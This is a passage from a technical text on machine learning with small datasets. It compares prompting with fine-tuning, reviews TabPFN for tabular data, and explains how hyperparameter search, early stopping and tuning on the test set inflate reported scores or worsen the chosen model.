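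Even without a collapse, the seed can create a false learning curve. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter model's error fell steadily from 4.9% to 3.5% as the training set grew to 2,600 examples. Averaged over three new seeds, the error was between 4.0% and 4.1% at every size.

### Putting the examples in the prompt

A language model can also use labelled examples without further training. The user puts them in the prompt, the text the model reads before answering. This avoids failed training runs, but the model has to process the examples again for every question.

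*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods on facts that could not have been in the model's pretraining data. One dataset described fictional celebrities in 3,600 training examples. For one group of celebrities, the name always came before the description in training, and in the test the model had to give the name from the description. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, was almost always right when the whole dataset was in its prompt, but its accuracy was near zero after fine-tuning on the same examples. The fine-tuned model always chose names from a second group, which had sometimes come after the description in training.

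The prompt's advantage was smaller in the other tests. Lampinen and colleagues also used made-up words in simple comparisons ("femp are more dangerous than glon"), in 69 syllogisms and in 2,200 short articles about an invented system of categories. The prompt generally gave better results on reversed statements and logical inferences, but hardly better ones on categories about which the training data gave only one fact. With a smaller version of Gemini, fine-tuning gave better results on some of the tests. The made-up words may have reduced the prompt's advantage, because accuracy with the prompt on the celebrity task fell sharply when nonsense replaced the names.

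Lampinen and colleagues improved fine-tuning by having a language model write rephrasings, reversals and inferences from the training examples, then adding these to the training set. Fine-tuning on the larger set often worked better than putting the original examples in the prompt.

Bornschein and colleagues tested the more common case, in which the new questions are of the same kind as the examples. They also tried a combination, in which they fine-tuned the model on prompts that contained examples and supplied examples again at test time. The table gives average accuracy on the 23 reasoning tasks, in percent.

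| Gemma-2 model | Examples | Fine-tuning | Prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 30 | 27.3 | 37.2 | 55.3 |
| 9 billion | 30 | 52.8 | 57.1 | 68.7 |
| 27 billion | 30 | 62.6 | 64.6 | 72.3 |
| 2 billion parameters | about 150 | 50.7 | 37.6 | 67.5 |
| 9 billion | about 150 | 69.7 | 56.6 | 78.7 |
| 27 billion | about 150 | 72.6 | 64.2 | 81.8 |

With 30 examples, prompting performed better than fine-tuning. With 150, fine-tuning performed much better, because the models made little use of additional examples in the prompt. Combining the two methods worked best throughout. The prompts contained no written instructions, so a user who can describe the task in words may get better results than those in the prompt column.

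The study also offers a way to choose training settings without a validation set. The model is tested on each new example before that example is added to the training data, and the user keeps the settings with the best running score. When the 9-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned on 150 examples, choosing settings this way for each task gave 69.7%, compared with 60.2% for the best single group of settings used on all tasks.

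The combination depends on which examples go into the training prompts. According to *Contrast Matters* (2026), a model trained with randomly chosen examples gains little from closely related ones later. A model trained only with similar examples tends to copy their answers and does worse when nothing similar is available. Training with a mix of random and similar examples avoided both problems.

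Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, used artificial languages with exact grammars, so no model could have seen the material before. They tested how well 18 models with up to 13 billion parameters could tell correct strings from strings with one error. The score was the AUC, the probability that a model rates a random correct string above a random faulty one. After fine-tuning on enough examples, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 examples in the prompt instead, model families averaged between 0.59 and 0.78. Prompting worked worst when the strings used tokens that had barely appeared in pretraining, while fine-tuning was less sensitive to them. On languages with altered grammar rules, the two methods did about equally well.

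These results favour putting the data in the prompt when there are only a few dozen examples, or when the model must draw new conclusions from stated facts. Fine-tuning is better for a hundred or more examples of a fixed task. These tests mostly used models from 2024 or earlier, so the crossover point may be different for the strongest current models.

### Tables of data

For a small table, such as 300 patients with 20 measurements each, boosted decision trees were long the standard choice. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether blood pressure is above 140. Boosting adds many small trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. Trees handle sudden thresholds easily, tend to ignore irrelevant columns and are unaffected by whether a column is in grams or kilograms. An ordinary network has to learn all this from the 300 rows. Convolution does not help,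 because neighbouring columns have no special relationship, and pretraining was difficult because every table has different columns.

TabPFN, a network for tables, gets around this by pretraining on artificial tables. Its developers generate a huge number of them from random rules, with different numbers of columns, kinds of relationship and amounts of noise. For each table, the network receives the labelled rows $D$ and the inputs $x$ of another row, and has to predict that row's label $y$. Pretraining minimises the average loss over all the tables:

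$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_w(y \mid x, D)\right].$$

Many functions fit a small dataset, and the network learns from pretraining on artificial tables which functions are more likely. The best possible prediction is an average over all the functions that could have produced the labelled rows, weighted by how plausible each one is. To use the network, someone enters their labelled rows together with the new ones and gets predictions in one pass, with no gradient descent. The labelled rows play the same role as examples in a prompt.

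The first version of TabPFN handled up to 1,000 rows and 100 columns. The second, which appeared in *Nature* in 2025, handled up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, as well as missing values and outliers. It was the first pretrained network for tables to beat tuned boosted trees on standard benchmarks, according to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report by its developers. Versions 2.5 and 2.6 accept up to 100,000 rows and 2,000 columns.

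Independent comparisons mostly support the claim for small tables. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) gives TabPFN an average score of 0.854 over 49 classification datasets, against 0.828 for XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.010 to 0.047. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost, another boosted-tree program, on 13 of 14 datasets for predicting whether borrowers default and 6 of 7 for predicting how much lenders lose when they do. Its AUC on the default datasets was higher by 0.015 on average. CatBoost won on two of the larger datasets, with 307,511 and 58,862 rows, and TabPFN's relative advantage tended to be smaller on larger tables.

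*Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports more mixed results on eight medical datasets. TabPFN-3 scored 0.842 on diabetes data and XGBoost scored 0.828, but both figures varied by more than 0.02 between repetitions. The clearest differences favoured XGBoost, which scored 0.819 to TabPFN-3's 0.792 on one collection of intensive-care records and 0.792 to 0.759 on another. Someone with a few hundred or a few thousand rows should therefore try TabPFN first, but run boosted trees as well.

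### Why the headline score can still mislead

A pretrained model's benchmark score can be too high because the model met the test examples in pretraining. If it has memorised the answers to a share $s$ of the test set and gets a fraction $a$ of the rest right, its score is

$$s + (1-s)\,a,$$

which exceeds its true accuracy by $s(1-a)$. With $s = 0.1$ and $a = 0.7$, the score is 73% instead of 70%. The user's own data is usually private or new, so this inflation becomes part of their shortfall.

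Outsiders can rarely search the pretraining data, so its overlap with a test set is hard to measure. Lampinen and colleagues tested their model before giving it any of the invented facts, and it scored near chance, as expected for facts it had not seen. This check works for invented facts but not for ordinary tasks, where a high score without examples may reflect skill rather than overlap. Kirouane and Petrocheilos report that overlap had inflated scores on their Greek benchmark and that standard checks had missed it.

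Overlap can also distort comparisons between methods. On MNLI, a public dataset of sentence pairs, Ghosh and colleagues found that fine-tuning was more robust than prompting to a change in the type of data. They found no such difference on their artificial languages. They also found signs that models had already been trained on MNLI, but they note that the dataset does not clearly separate familiar from unfamiliar tasks. TabPFN's artificial tables avoid direct overlap, but developers can still choose between versions of the model by their benchmark scores.

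A reported score may also come from an unusually lucky run. Dodge and colleagues' best RTE result with BERT was 77.3%, about 7 points above earlier published figures for the same model. It was the highest score from 625 runs, measured on a validation set of 277 examples. A user who fine-tunes BERT once should expect a much lower score, even with the same data and settings.

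## How a search over settings inflates the score and can worsen the model

Part of the winning validation score in a hyperparameter search is usually due to luck, as it was for Dodge and colleagues' best BERT run. The search can also replace a good configuration with a worse one that happened to score better.

### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose a configuration has a true accuracy of $p$ and someone scores it on $m$ validation examples. Each answer is right with probability $p$, so the measured accuracy has a standard error of

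$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}.$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $m = 100$, this is 4.9 points. The error of a single score averages out to zero, but the error of the best of several scores does not. Suppose $T$ configurations all have the same true accuracy and their errors $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_T$ are independent and roughly normally distributed. The winner's score then exceeds the truth by the largest error. For any positive number $s$,

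$$e^{\,s\,\mathbb{E}[\max \varepsilon_t]} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\,s \max \varepsilon_t}\right] \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\,s\varepsilon_t}\right] = T\,e^{\,s^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

The first inequality holds because the exponential function curves upwards, and the second because the largest of several positive terms is at most their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by $s$ gives an upper limit of $\ln T/s + s\sigma^2/2$, which is smallest when $s = \sqrt{2\ln T}/\sigma$. The result is

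$$\mathbb{E}[\max \varepsilon_t] \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\ln T}.$$

For 30 configurations, the limit is 2.61 standard errors, or 12.8 points. The exact expected maximum of 30 normal errors is 2.04 standard errors, or 10 points. The winner therefore appears to be about 70% accurate, even though all 30 configurations have a true accuracy of 60%. The table gives the exact expected inflation, in points, for a true accuracy of 60%.

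| Configurations tried | 100 validation examples | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.5 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 30 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 12.3 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 15.9 | 5.0 | 1.6 |

Inflation grows slowly with the number of configurations tried and shrinks with the square root of the validation set's size. Searching ten configurations on 100 validation examples inflates the score more than searching 1,000 configurations on 1,000 examples.

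### Why the inflation is usually smaller

These figures assume independent errors, but the configurations are usually scored on the same validation examples. If those examples are unusually hard, all the scores fall together, and this shared error doesn't affect which configuration scores highest. When every pair of errors has a correlation of $\rho$, the expected inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so a correlation of 0.75 would halve it from 10 points to 5.

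*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) reports that, across 2,047 datasets, choosing the best of up to 11 algorithms by their held-out scores produced no more inflation than using a single candidate. The paper attributes this to the high correlation between the algorithms' errors. The size of the effect, 0.013 in AUC, is harder to interpret because the paper reports it even for one candidate, when there is nothing to select.

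Real differences between configurations also reduce the inflation. If one configuration is truly 20 points better than the others, it will almost always win, and it doesn't need luck to do so. Suppose the true accuracies are themselves normally distributed, with a standard deviation of $d$, and the errors are independent. The winner's expected inflation is then

$$2.04 \times \frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + d^2}}$$

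for 30 configurations. With $\sigma = 4.9$ points and $d = 10$ points, this comes to 4.4 points instead of 10. The winner is also truly better than the average configuration by about 18 points, so the search is well worth doing. It is least useful when the configurations hardly differ, and that is also when its winning score is most misleading.

### A misleading score and a bad choice

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, distinguish between an inflated score and a search that ends with a worse model. Let $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_T$ be the configurations in the order of the search, and let $\lambda_t^*$ be the leader after $t$ of them, meaning the one with the best validation score so far. They define the two quantities in terms of error. In terms of validation accuracy $V$ and true accuracy $A$, they are

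$$\text{meta-overfitting} = V(\lambda_T^*) - A(\lambda_T^*),$$

$$\text{overtuning} = \max_{t \le T} A(\lambda_t^*) - A(\lambda_T^*).$$

Meta-overfitting is the gap between the winner's score and its true accuracy. Overtuning is how far the winner's true accuracy falls below that of the best configuration that led during the search. This invented search starts with the default configuration.

| Configuration | Validation accuracy | True accuracy | Leader at this point |
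|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (default) | 62 | 60 | 1 |
| 2 | 66 | 63 | 2 |
| 3 | 64 | 67 | 2 |
| 4 | 70 | 65 | 4 |
| 5 | 71 | 59 | 5 |

After four configurations, the leader scores 70% but its true accuracy is 65%, so meta-overfitting is 5 points. Overtuning is zero because each new leader had higher true accuracy than the one before. The fifth configuration then takes the lead by one point, scoring 71%, but its true accuracy is 59%. Meta-overfitting rises to 12 points and overtuning to 6, and the user ends up with a model worse than the default.

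Configuration 3 was the best of all, but it never had the highest validation score, so it does not count towards overtuning. Schneider and colleagues measure such cases separately as test regret, the gap between the selected configuration and the truly best one tried. In the example, test regret is 2 points after four configurations and 8 after five.

To compare searches on different tasks, they divide overtuning by the largest true improvement that any leader made over the first configuration. In the example, this relative overtuning is $6/(65-60) = 1.2$. A value of 1 means that the search lost its entire gain, and a higher value means that it ended with a configuration worse than the first.

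Meta-overfitting inflates a published result when researchers report the validation score of the winning settings. Overtuning makes the model itself worse, so the harm remains even if they score the model on new data. Schneider and colleagues consider meta-overfitting the lesser concern for tuning, since adding five points to every validation score would not change which settings win. But it matters more than overtuning to a reader deciding whether to believe a published accuracy.

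### How often tuning backfires

Schneider and colleagues looked for overtuning in the records of seven earlier studies, which had scored many configurations on both validation and test data. Most of the data was in tables, and the models included boosted trees, linear models and neural networks. They excluded the 38.5% of searches in which no leader improved on the first configuration by at least 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, because calculating relative overtuning would then mean dividing by a number close to zero.

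About 60% of the remaining searches had no overtuning. About 10% lost less than a tenth of their gain, and about 20% lost more than that but not all of it. The last 10% lost their whole gain or ended up worse than they started. The studies differed widely. One had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half the searches had some and over 15% lost their whole gain.

The 10% figure excludes the searches that Schneider and colleagues set aside. Some of those may have only done harm, which would make the problem more common. Relative overtuning can also make a trivial loss look severe, because a search that gains 0.2 points and then loses them counts as a total loss. The test scores are also noisy, so an earlier leader can look better than the winner by luck.

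*Physics-Informed Machine Learning Under Small-Data Constraints* (2026) describes a case in which tuning made a model worse, though the models were much simpler than deep networks. The paper compares models of abrasive water jet cutting, and each score in the search came from only about 16 validation examples per fold. Trying 60 configurations reduced the typical error of two sensitive models by 0.078 and 0.093 mm. But it raised the error of a two-stage model, which adds a flexible curve to a physical formula, from 0.432 to 0.504 mm.

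Cawley and Talbot described the problem in 2010 using kernel methods, a family that includes support vector machines. As Schneider and colleagues recount, Cawley and Talbot's experiments on artificial data showed validation performance improving while test performance got worse. Their evidence from real datasets was more limited, showing that a more flexible kernel, with more settings to tune, could overfit the validation data more than a simpler one.

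### What makes the problem worse

One of the seven studies, *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization* (Nagler, Schneider and colleagues, 2024), varied the conditions systematically. It tested a small neural network, a linear model and two kinds of boosted trees on ten two-class datasets. Schneider and colleagues analysed 14,400 of the study's searches, each with 500 randomly chosen configurations. The table gives the predictions of their fitted equations for the neural network, in points of accuracy. The equations add up the effect of each condition, so the values for particular combinations are approximate.

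| Examples for training and validation | How the search scores each configuration | Meta-overfitting | Test regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | one split, 20% for validation | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| 500 | five random splits | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 500 | 5-fold cross-validation | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 500 | 5-fold cross-validation, repeated five times | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | one split, 20% for validation | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 5,000 | one split, 20% for validation | 2.2 | 1.3 |

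Using 5-fold cross-validation on 500 examples reduced the inflation more than doubling the data and keeping a single split. But even with repeated cross-validation, the score of the winning settings was about two points too high.

The metric also mattered. Compared with accuracy, AUC doubled the odds of some overtuning, but when overtuning occurred, the relative loss was about 20% smaller. Log loss (cross-entropy) raised the odds by a quarter and more than halved the relative loss. A likely reason for the smaller relative loss is that log loss uses the probability a model gives to each correct label, whereas accuracy only counts whether the answer was right.

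The neural network had about 3.3 times the linear model's odds of overtuning, and CatBoost, one of the boosted-tree programs, had five times the linear model's odds. But in two of the other studies, neural networks were more prone to overtuning than boosted trees. Longer searches raised the odds at first, but the effect levelled off after roughly 380 configurations.

The time limit for tuning can also affect comparisons between models. *TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical tables, gives every model the same tuning time but cautions that this does not make the searches equally thorough. A fast model can try more configurations than a slow one, so it has more chances to get a high validation score by luck.

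### Searches that learn from the validation set

Random search chooses settings without using earlier results. Bayesian optimisation uses the scores so far to predict which settings will do well, then tries those next. It usually finds good settings sooner, but it can also favour settings that fit the peculiarities of the validation set.

Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn (2025), in *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, separated this effect from ordinary selection by measuring the average inflation of all the configurations proposed at each step, not just of the winners. They ran random search and Bayesian optimisation 100 times each on each of 64 tabular datasets, with 250 configurations per search and, on the larger datasets, 500 validation examples. The searches chose among many standard algorithms for tables as well as their settings. Under random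 search, the average inflation should stay near zero. Under Bayesian optimisation, it rose during the search on 25 of 29 two-class datasets and 16 of 19 with more classes, but on only 3 of 16 datasets where the task was to predict a number.

After Bayesian optimisation, the winner's validation accuracy was too high by an average of 3.3 points for the two-class datasets and 2.9 points for those with more classes. The median was 2.3 points for both, so a few datasets with large gaps raised the averages. With 10-fold cross-validation, the average gap was 1.8 points on four two-class datasets. Part of that difference may come from the choice of datasets, but on one dataset tested both ways, cross-validation cut the gap from 2.2 to 1.3 points.

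Steering a search by earlier validation scores adds little inflation when the validation set is small. On the same dataset, with 100 validation examples, the inflation after Bayesian optimisation was only 1.1 times that after random search, but with 5,000 it was 3.3 times. Most of the inflation on a small set comes from chance, which shrinks faster than the effect of steering as the set grows. Bayesian optimisation still found configurations with higher test accuracy than random search did.

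Schneider and colleagues also found that two Bayesian methods raised the odds of overtuning by 9% and 21% compared with random search, but reduced its relative size by about a quarter. One of them lowered test regret by 0.2 points of AUC, and the other had no clear effect on test regret.

Agbaria's bachelor's thesis, *Meta-overfitting and Overtuning of Small Language Models Binary Classification Task Fine-tuning* (2026), extends this work to pretrained language models. Agbaria ran 480 searches of 30 configurations each, using four models with 2 to 33 million parameters. On SST-2, a film review classification task with 8,980 validation examples, the winner's score was 0.2 points too high on average, and the loss from overtuning was 0.04 points. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a text and had 1,257 validation examples, the figures were 0.9 and 0.28 points. Bayesian optimisation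 led to more overtuning than random search, whereas Schneider and colleagues found smaller losses with Bayesian optimisation, but two tasks are too few to settle the disagreement.

The next table compares the measured inflation with the inflation calculated for the best of $T$ equally good, independent configurations. The calculation assumes true accuracies of 80%, 85%, 70% and 90% in the table's rows, from top to bottom.

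| Search | Validation examples | Configurations | Calculated inflation | Measured inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider and colleagues: small network, 500 examples, one split | 100 | 500 | 12.1 | 4.8 |
| Schröder and colleagues: one two-class dataset, Bayesian optimisation | 500 | 250 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| Agbaria: BoolQ | 1,257 | 30 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Agbaria: SST-2 | 8,980 | 30 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The measured inflation is between a third and a half of the calculated value in every case. Correlated errors and real differences between configurations probably explain most of the gap. In the first row, retraining the winner on all 500 examples before testing also hid some of the inflation, because the extra data made the model better than the one scored in validation. The same can happen with images. In Brigato and Mougiakakou's search on 500 CIFAR-10 examples, the winner scored slightly higher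 on the test set than in validation.

### Remedies within the search

*On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (Buturović, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on deep networks. Buturović tuned two pretrained image networks, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, on between 100 and 3,000 medical images. For each condition, he ran 25 Bayesian optimisation searches of 50 configurations each. He then retrained the best configuration from each search on all the images and compared its validation AUC with its AUC on a test set of at least 2,000 images. The table shows how much 5-fold cross-validation narrowed the gap between these two AUCs, compared with a single fixed split.

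| Images | Chest X-rays, ResNet-18 | Skin lesions, ResNet-18 | Chest X-rays, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.116 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 300 | 0.030 | 0.041 | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.023 | 0.017 |
| 3,000 | 0.012 | 0.017 | 0.011 |

A single split of 100 X-rays leaves 20 for validation, and only four or five of those show pneumonia. AUC then depends on how the network ranks those few images against the others. Cross-validation uses all 100 images for scoring. Buturović counted validation scores that were too low as well as too high, so the table measures reliability in general, not only inflation.

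Cross-validation made the score much more trustworthy but usually didn't make the model much better. With 100 X-rays, it raised the test AUC of ResNet-18 by 0.051, but with 100 skin lesions the gain was 0.007, well within the uncertainty. With 1,000 images or more, no gain exceeded 0.005. Cross-validation also took about five times as much computation. On a natural-image task with 200 classes and at least 2,000 images, the gap between validation and test AUC was negligible with every method.

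Repeating 5-fold cross-validation five times takes 25 training runs per configuration. In the small-network table above, the repeated version removed 2.8 points of inflation, and a single 5-fold cross-validation removed 2.0. For a deep network, a user might reasonably run cross-validation once, or repeat it only for the few best configurations. The winner's score is still biased with either version, and an unbiased score requires nested cross-validation or an untouched test set.

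Reshuffling, a remedy that takes less computation, draws a new random split for every configuration. Nagler (2025) explains that this leaves the variance of each score unchanged but makes the errors in different configurations' scores less correlated. With a fixed split, similar configurations share errors, so a whole region of poor settings can look good. New splits make this less likely but make it harder to compare any two configurations. In theory, reshuffling does not help ordinary cross-validation, which already uses every example for scoring.

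Reshuffling can improve the choice of model while making its score less believable. In searches that used a single split and AUC, Schneider and colleagues found that reshuffling cut the odds of overtuning by 23% and lowered test regret by 0.6 points, but raised meta-overfitting by 5.5 points. This rise is expected from the factor $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, because the best of several scores is higher when their errors are less correlated. Across all the study's conditions, though, reshuffling made overtuning slightly more common. Buturović found that reshuffling widened the gap between validation and test scores in 11 of 12 comparisons on medical images and did not consistently improve the final model.

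Schneider and colleagues found that ending the search early, once further gains looked smaller than the noise, helped only modestly, making overtuning about a quarter smaller when it occurred. They tested this only with 5-fold cross-validation, which had already removed much of the problem. Ending the search too soon can also miss better configurations.

They also review more cautious ways to choose the final configuration. One is to hold back extra data for this choice, but in a 2018 study of support vector machines on 118 datasets, Lévesque found that this made the final models worse because it left less data for the search. Another, which Ng proposed in 1997, is to choose a configuration somewhat below the top of the validation ranking. This worked on noisy artificial data but could be too cautious when there was less noise.

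No remedy seems to help everywhere. At the COSEAL workshop in 2026, Schröder, Baratchi and colleagues presented preliminary results from a large comparison of remedies on tabular data. Some remedies worked where overtuning was strongest, as with small datasets or a single validation split, but could make the final model worse where overtuning was weak or absent.

### Choosing the epoch is also a search

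A network changes with every epoch, so 100 epochs of training produce 100 slightly different models. Early stopping scores them on validation data and keeps the best. It can prevent a network from fitting noise late in training, but it also searches over up to 100 candidates. *Early Stopping without a Validation Set* (2017) points out that a small validation set can lead to a poor stopping decision, while a larger one leaves less data for training.

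Neighbouring epochs give similar predictions, so 100 epochs give far fewer than 100 independent chances of a lucky score. Even a few chances can noticeably inflate a cross-validation score if each fold reports the score at its own best epoch. Suppose there are 100 examples with random labels from two equally common classes, so the true accuracy is 50%. Each of five folds has 20 examples, and its score has a standard error of 11.2 points. If the epochs are equivalent to ten independent models, the best epoch in each fold scores about 17 points too high. Every fold has this bias, so averaging the folds does not remove it, and the reported accuracy is about 67%.

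If the user instead chooses one epoch for all five folds, based on their average score, the relevant standard error is 5 points, because the average covers all 100 examples. The expected inflation falls to about 8 points. Choosing a separate epoch for each fold therefore inflates the score more than twice as much, even with the same data and networks.

Rajabi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Amplified Early Stopping Bias*, used simulated and real data to test the effect of choosing the stopping epoch during cross-validation. On random data, where an unbiased AUC estimate would be about 50%, the procedure could produce estimates above 90%. The overestimation grew with network depth and was especially severe in small datasets, but it persisted across the sample sizes, architectures and network sizes they tried. They note that small datasets are common in work on physiological signals, so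 published scores in that field may be at particular risk of this bias.

An AUC above 90% takes a great deal of luck. For random predictions on a fold with $a$ examples of one class and $b$ of the other, the standard error of the AUC is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a+b+1}{12\,ab}}.$$

When a fold has five examples of each class, the AUC of a model that guesses at random has a standard deviation of 0.19, and the best of about 35 such independent models would be expected to reach 0.9. With ten examples of each class, it would take nearly 500 models. Luck can therefore explain such extreme scores only when the folds are very small or the network's predictions change a great deal between epochs.

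On real data, the bias can be much smaller. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* estimates that choosing the stopping point on the test data adds 0.008 to the AUC on average and raises it in 76% of the 2,047 datasets. Those experiments covered iterative algorithms in general, and luck can raise the score less when a dataset has a real pattern to learn. A large test set also reduces the bias. Brigato and Iocchi, as well as Zhouluo, reported the best test accuracy reached during training, but the standard error on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images is at most half a percentage point.

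A user can avoid this bias by training for a fixed number of epochs. *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026) compared this approach with early stopping for networks that predict survival, using the breast cancer dataset METABRIC. Networks trained for 300 epochs generally did better than those with early stopping, although one network scored slightly higher on one measure when it stopped early. This is only one dataset, and 300 epochs could be far too many or too few for another. Buturović instead treated the number of epochs as a hyperparameter, with values from 10 to 50, and chose it together with the learning rate and weight decay. With cross-validation, all five folds then use the same number of epochs, as does the final network trained on all the data.

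## How much tuning on the test set matters

In test-tuning, researchers choose the hyperparameters that score highest on the test set and then report that score. The reported score is biased upward, just as the highest validation score is when researchers tune on a validation set.

Researchers can tune on the test set without intending to cheat. Most of them cannot see the official test labels for ImageNet or for GLUE, a collection of language tasks that includes RTE, MRPC and CoLA. They therefore often use the labelled validation split (called the development split in GLUE) both to choose a model and to report its accuracy. Fregonara and colleagues list prominent examples. For the smaller GLUE tasks, BERT's developers restarted training several times and kept the model that did best on the development split. The official ImageNet example for PyTorch, a widely used programming library, scores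 the network on the validation split after every epoch and keeps the best version. The published code for several well-known vision transformers labels the validation split "test" in its output.

### An experiment with 36,000 networks

Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10, the three GLUE tasks and MNIST-1D, an artificial dataset that turns handwritten digits into short signals. They used eight network designs per dataset, which gives 40 combinations. The CIFAR-10 and MNIST-1D networks started from random parameters, and the language models were pretrained. For each combination, they repeated these steps 30 times:

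1. Draw a training set from all the examples with replacement, which leaves about 37% of them unused. Split the unused ones at random into a validation half and a test half.
2. Train the network with 30 randomly chosen configurations, each with its own random seed.
3. Find the configuration that did best on the validation set and the one that did best on the test set, and compare their test scores.

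The difference between the two scores is the gain from tuning on the test set. It cannot be negative, because the second score is the highest of the 30. On average it also equals the inflation, because the two halves are interchangeable. Configurations chosen on either half are equally good on average, and the test score of the one chosen on the validation half is unbiased.

The table gives the range over the eight networks for each dataset, in points of accuracy. The last column gives the standard error due to test set size alone, calculated at the networks' average accuracy.

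| Dataset | Test examples | Gain from test-tuning | Run-to-run standard deviation | Standard error from test-set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.08–0.18 | 0.21–0.29 | 0.23 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.20–0.85 | 0.76–0.97 | 0.90 |
| MRPC | 750 | 0.99–1.58 | 1.21–1.41 | 1.3 |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 0.72–1.56 | 1.76–2.54 | 1.8 |
| RTE | 509 | 1.26–2.81 | 1.75–2.73 | 2.1 |

On CIFAR-10, the gain was zero in 48% of the repeats, nearly always because the same configuration scored highest on both sets. On MRPC, the gain was zero in only 13% of the repeats.

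The MNIST-1D results suggest that the gain was larger on RTE than on CIFAR-10 because RTE's test set is smaller, not because of pretraining. The MNIST-1D networks were not pretrained, yet they gained about as much as the pretrained models did on MRPC, whose test set is almost the same size.

Fregonara and colleagues stress that the average gain was smaller than the run-to-run standard deviation in 35 of the 40 combinations. That comparison understates the effect of test-tuning. Most of the run-to-run variation comes from the limited size of the test set, as the last column shows, so it rises and falls with the gain. Averaging 30 runs also reduces the random error by a factor of about 5.5 but leaves the bias from test-tuning unchanged.

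Choosing hyperparameters is a weak way to fit a test set. When Fregonara and colleagues trained the networks directly on the test examples, accuracy reached 99% to 100%. Tuning hyperparameters on the test set closed at most 9.6% of the gap between the accuracy from tuning on validation data and this ceiling.

### Do the rankings survive?

Tuning on the test set matters less for choosing the best method if it raises every score by a similar amount. When Fregonara and colleagues tuned all eight networks this way, the average scores rose by similar amounts, and the order did not change on CIFAR-10, MNIST-1D or RTE. On each of MRPC and CoLA, one neighbouring pair swapped places, but the networks in those pairs differed by only 0.30 and 0.14 points, far less than the run-to-run standard deviation. The best network stayed the best on every dataset. They do not recommend tuning on the test set,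 but conclude that results obtained this way can be compared fairly with one another and that researchers who do it should say so.

However, when only one network at a time was tuned on the test set, 18 of the 40 overtook at least one rival. On RTE, for example, BERT's score rose from 67.9% to 69.6%, putting it ahead of two models that had scored higher. A new method tuned on the test set can therefore beat a baseline tuned on the validation set without being any better.

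The rankings held up when every network had 30 trials on the same test set and results were averaged over 30 repeats. Published comparisons may not meet these conditions. If someone test-tunes both methods but tries 100 configurations of their own and five of the baseline, the expected inflation is roughly twice as large for their own method, assuming the configurations are about equally good. Within a single repeat, test-tuning changed the order of 1.0 to 3.6 of the 28 possible pairs of networks, depending on the dataset. Repeating the experiment with ordinary validation-tuning changed 2.5 to 7.2 pairs, so a ranking from one run is unreliable with either kind of tuning.

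The experiment used only random search. Someone who studies the test scores and adjusts the network by hand could fit the test set more closely. Fregonara and colleagues also tried 100 configurations instead of 30 for one MNIST-1D network, and the gain remained small compared with the noise. But that run had 10,000 test examples, so it is weak evidence about a long search on a small test set. The smallest dataset in the study had 2,767 examples. A user with 300 might have only 60 for testing, and the gain from tuning on them could be considerably larger.

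### Benchmarks reused for years

Researchers have tuned networks on the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for more than a decade, learning from one another's published scores. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls the resulting problem adaptive overfitting. It advises organisers of repeated competitions to keep several test sets and, after each round, use the old test set for validation.

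*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) explains that inflation depends on whether someone designs their models before or after seeing test scores. If they design all the models first and then score them together, a test set of 10,000 examples can inflate the best score only slightly. If they see each score before designing the next model, they can combine information from the earlier scores and inflate the result more. Suppose 1,000 test examples have random labels from two classes, and someone submits 100 sets of random guesses. The best set will score about 54%. If they instead reverse every guess in the sets that scored below 50% and take a majority vote of all 100 sets, the vote will score about 60% on those examples, though its true accuracy is still 50%.

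In practice, long reuse has done much less damage. On the new test images that Recht and colleagues collected, ImageNet models lost 11 to 14 points, a similar loss to the worst on CIFAR-10. The new CIFAR-10 accuracy closely followed a straight line:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.69 \times \text{old accuracy} - 72.7.$$

Each point of accuracy gained on the old images came with a gain of 1.69 points on the new ones, and 1.11 points in the case of ImageNet. If the models had overfit the old images, the gain on the new ones would have been less than one point.

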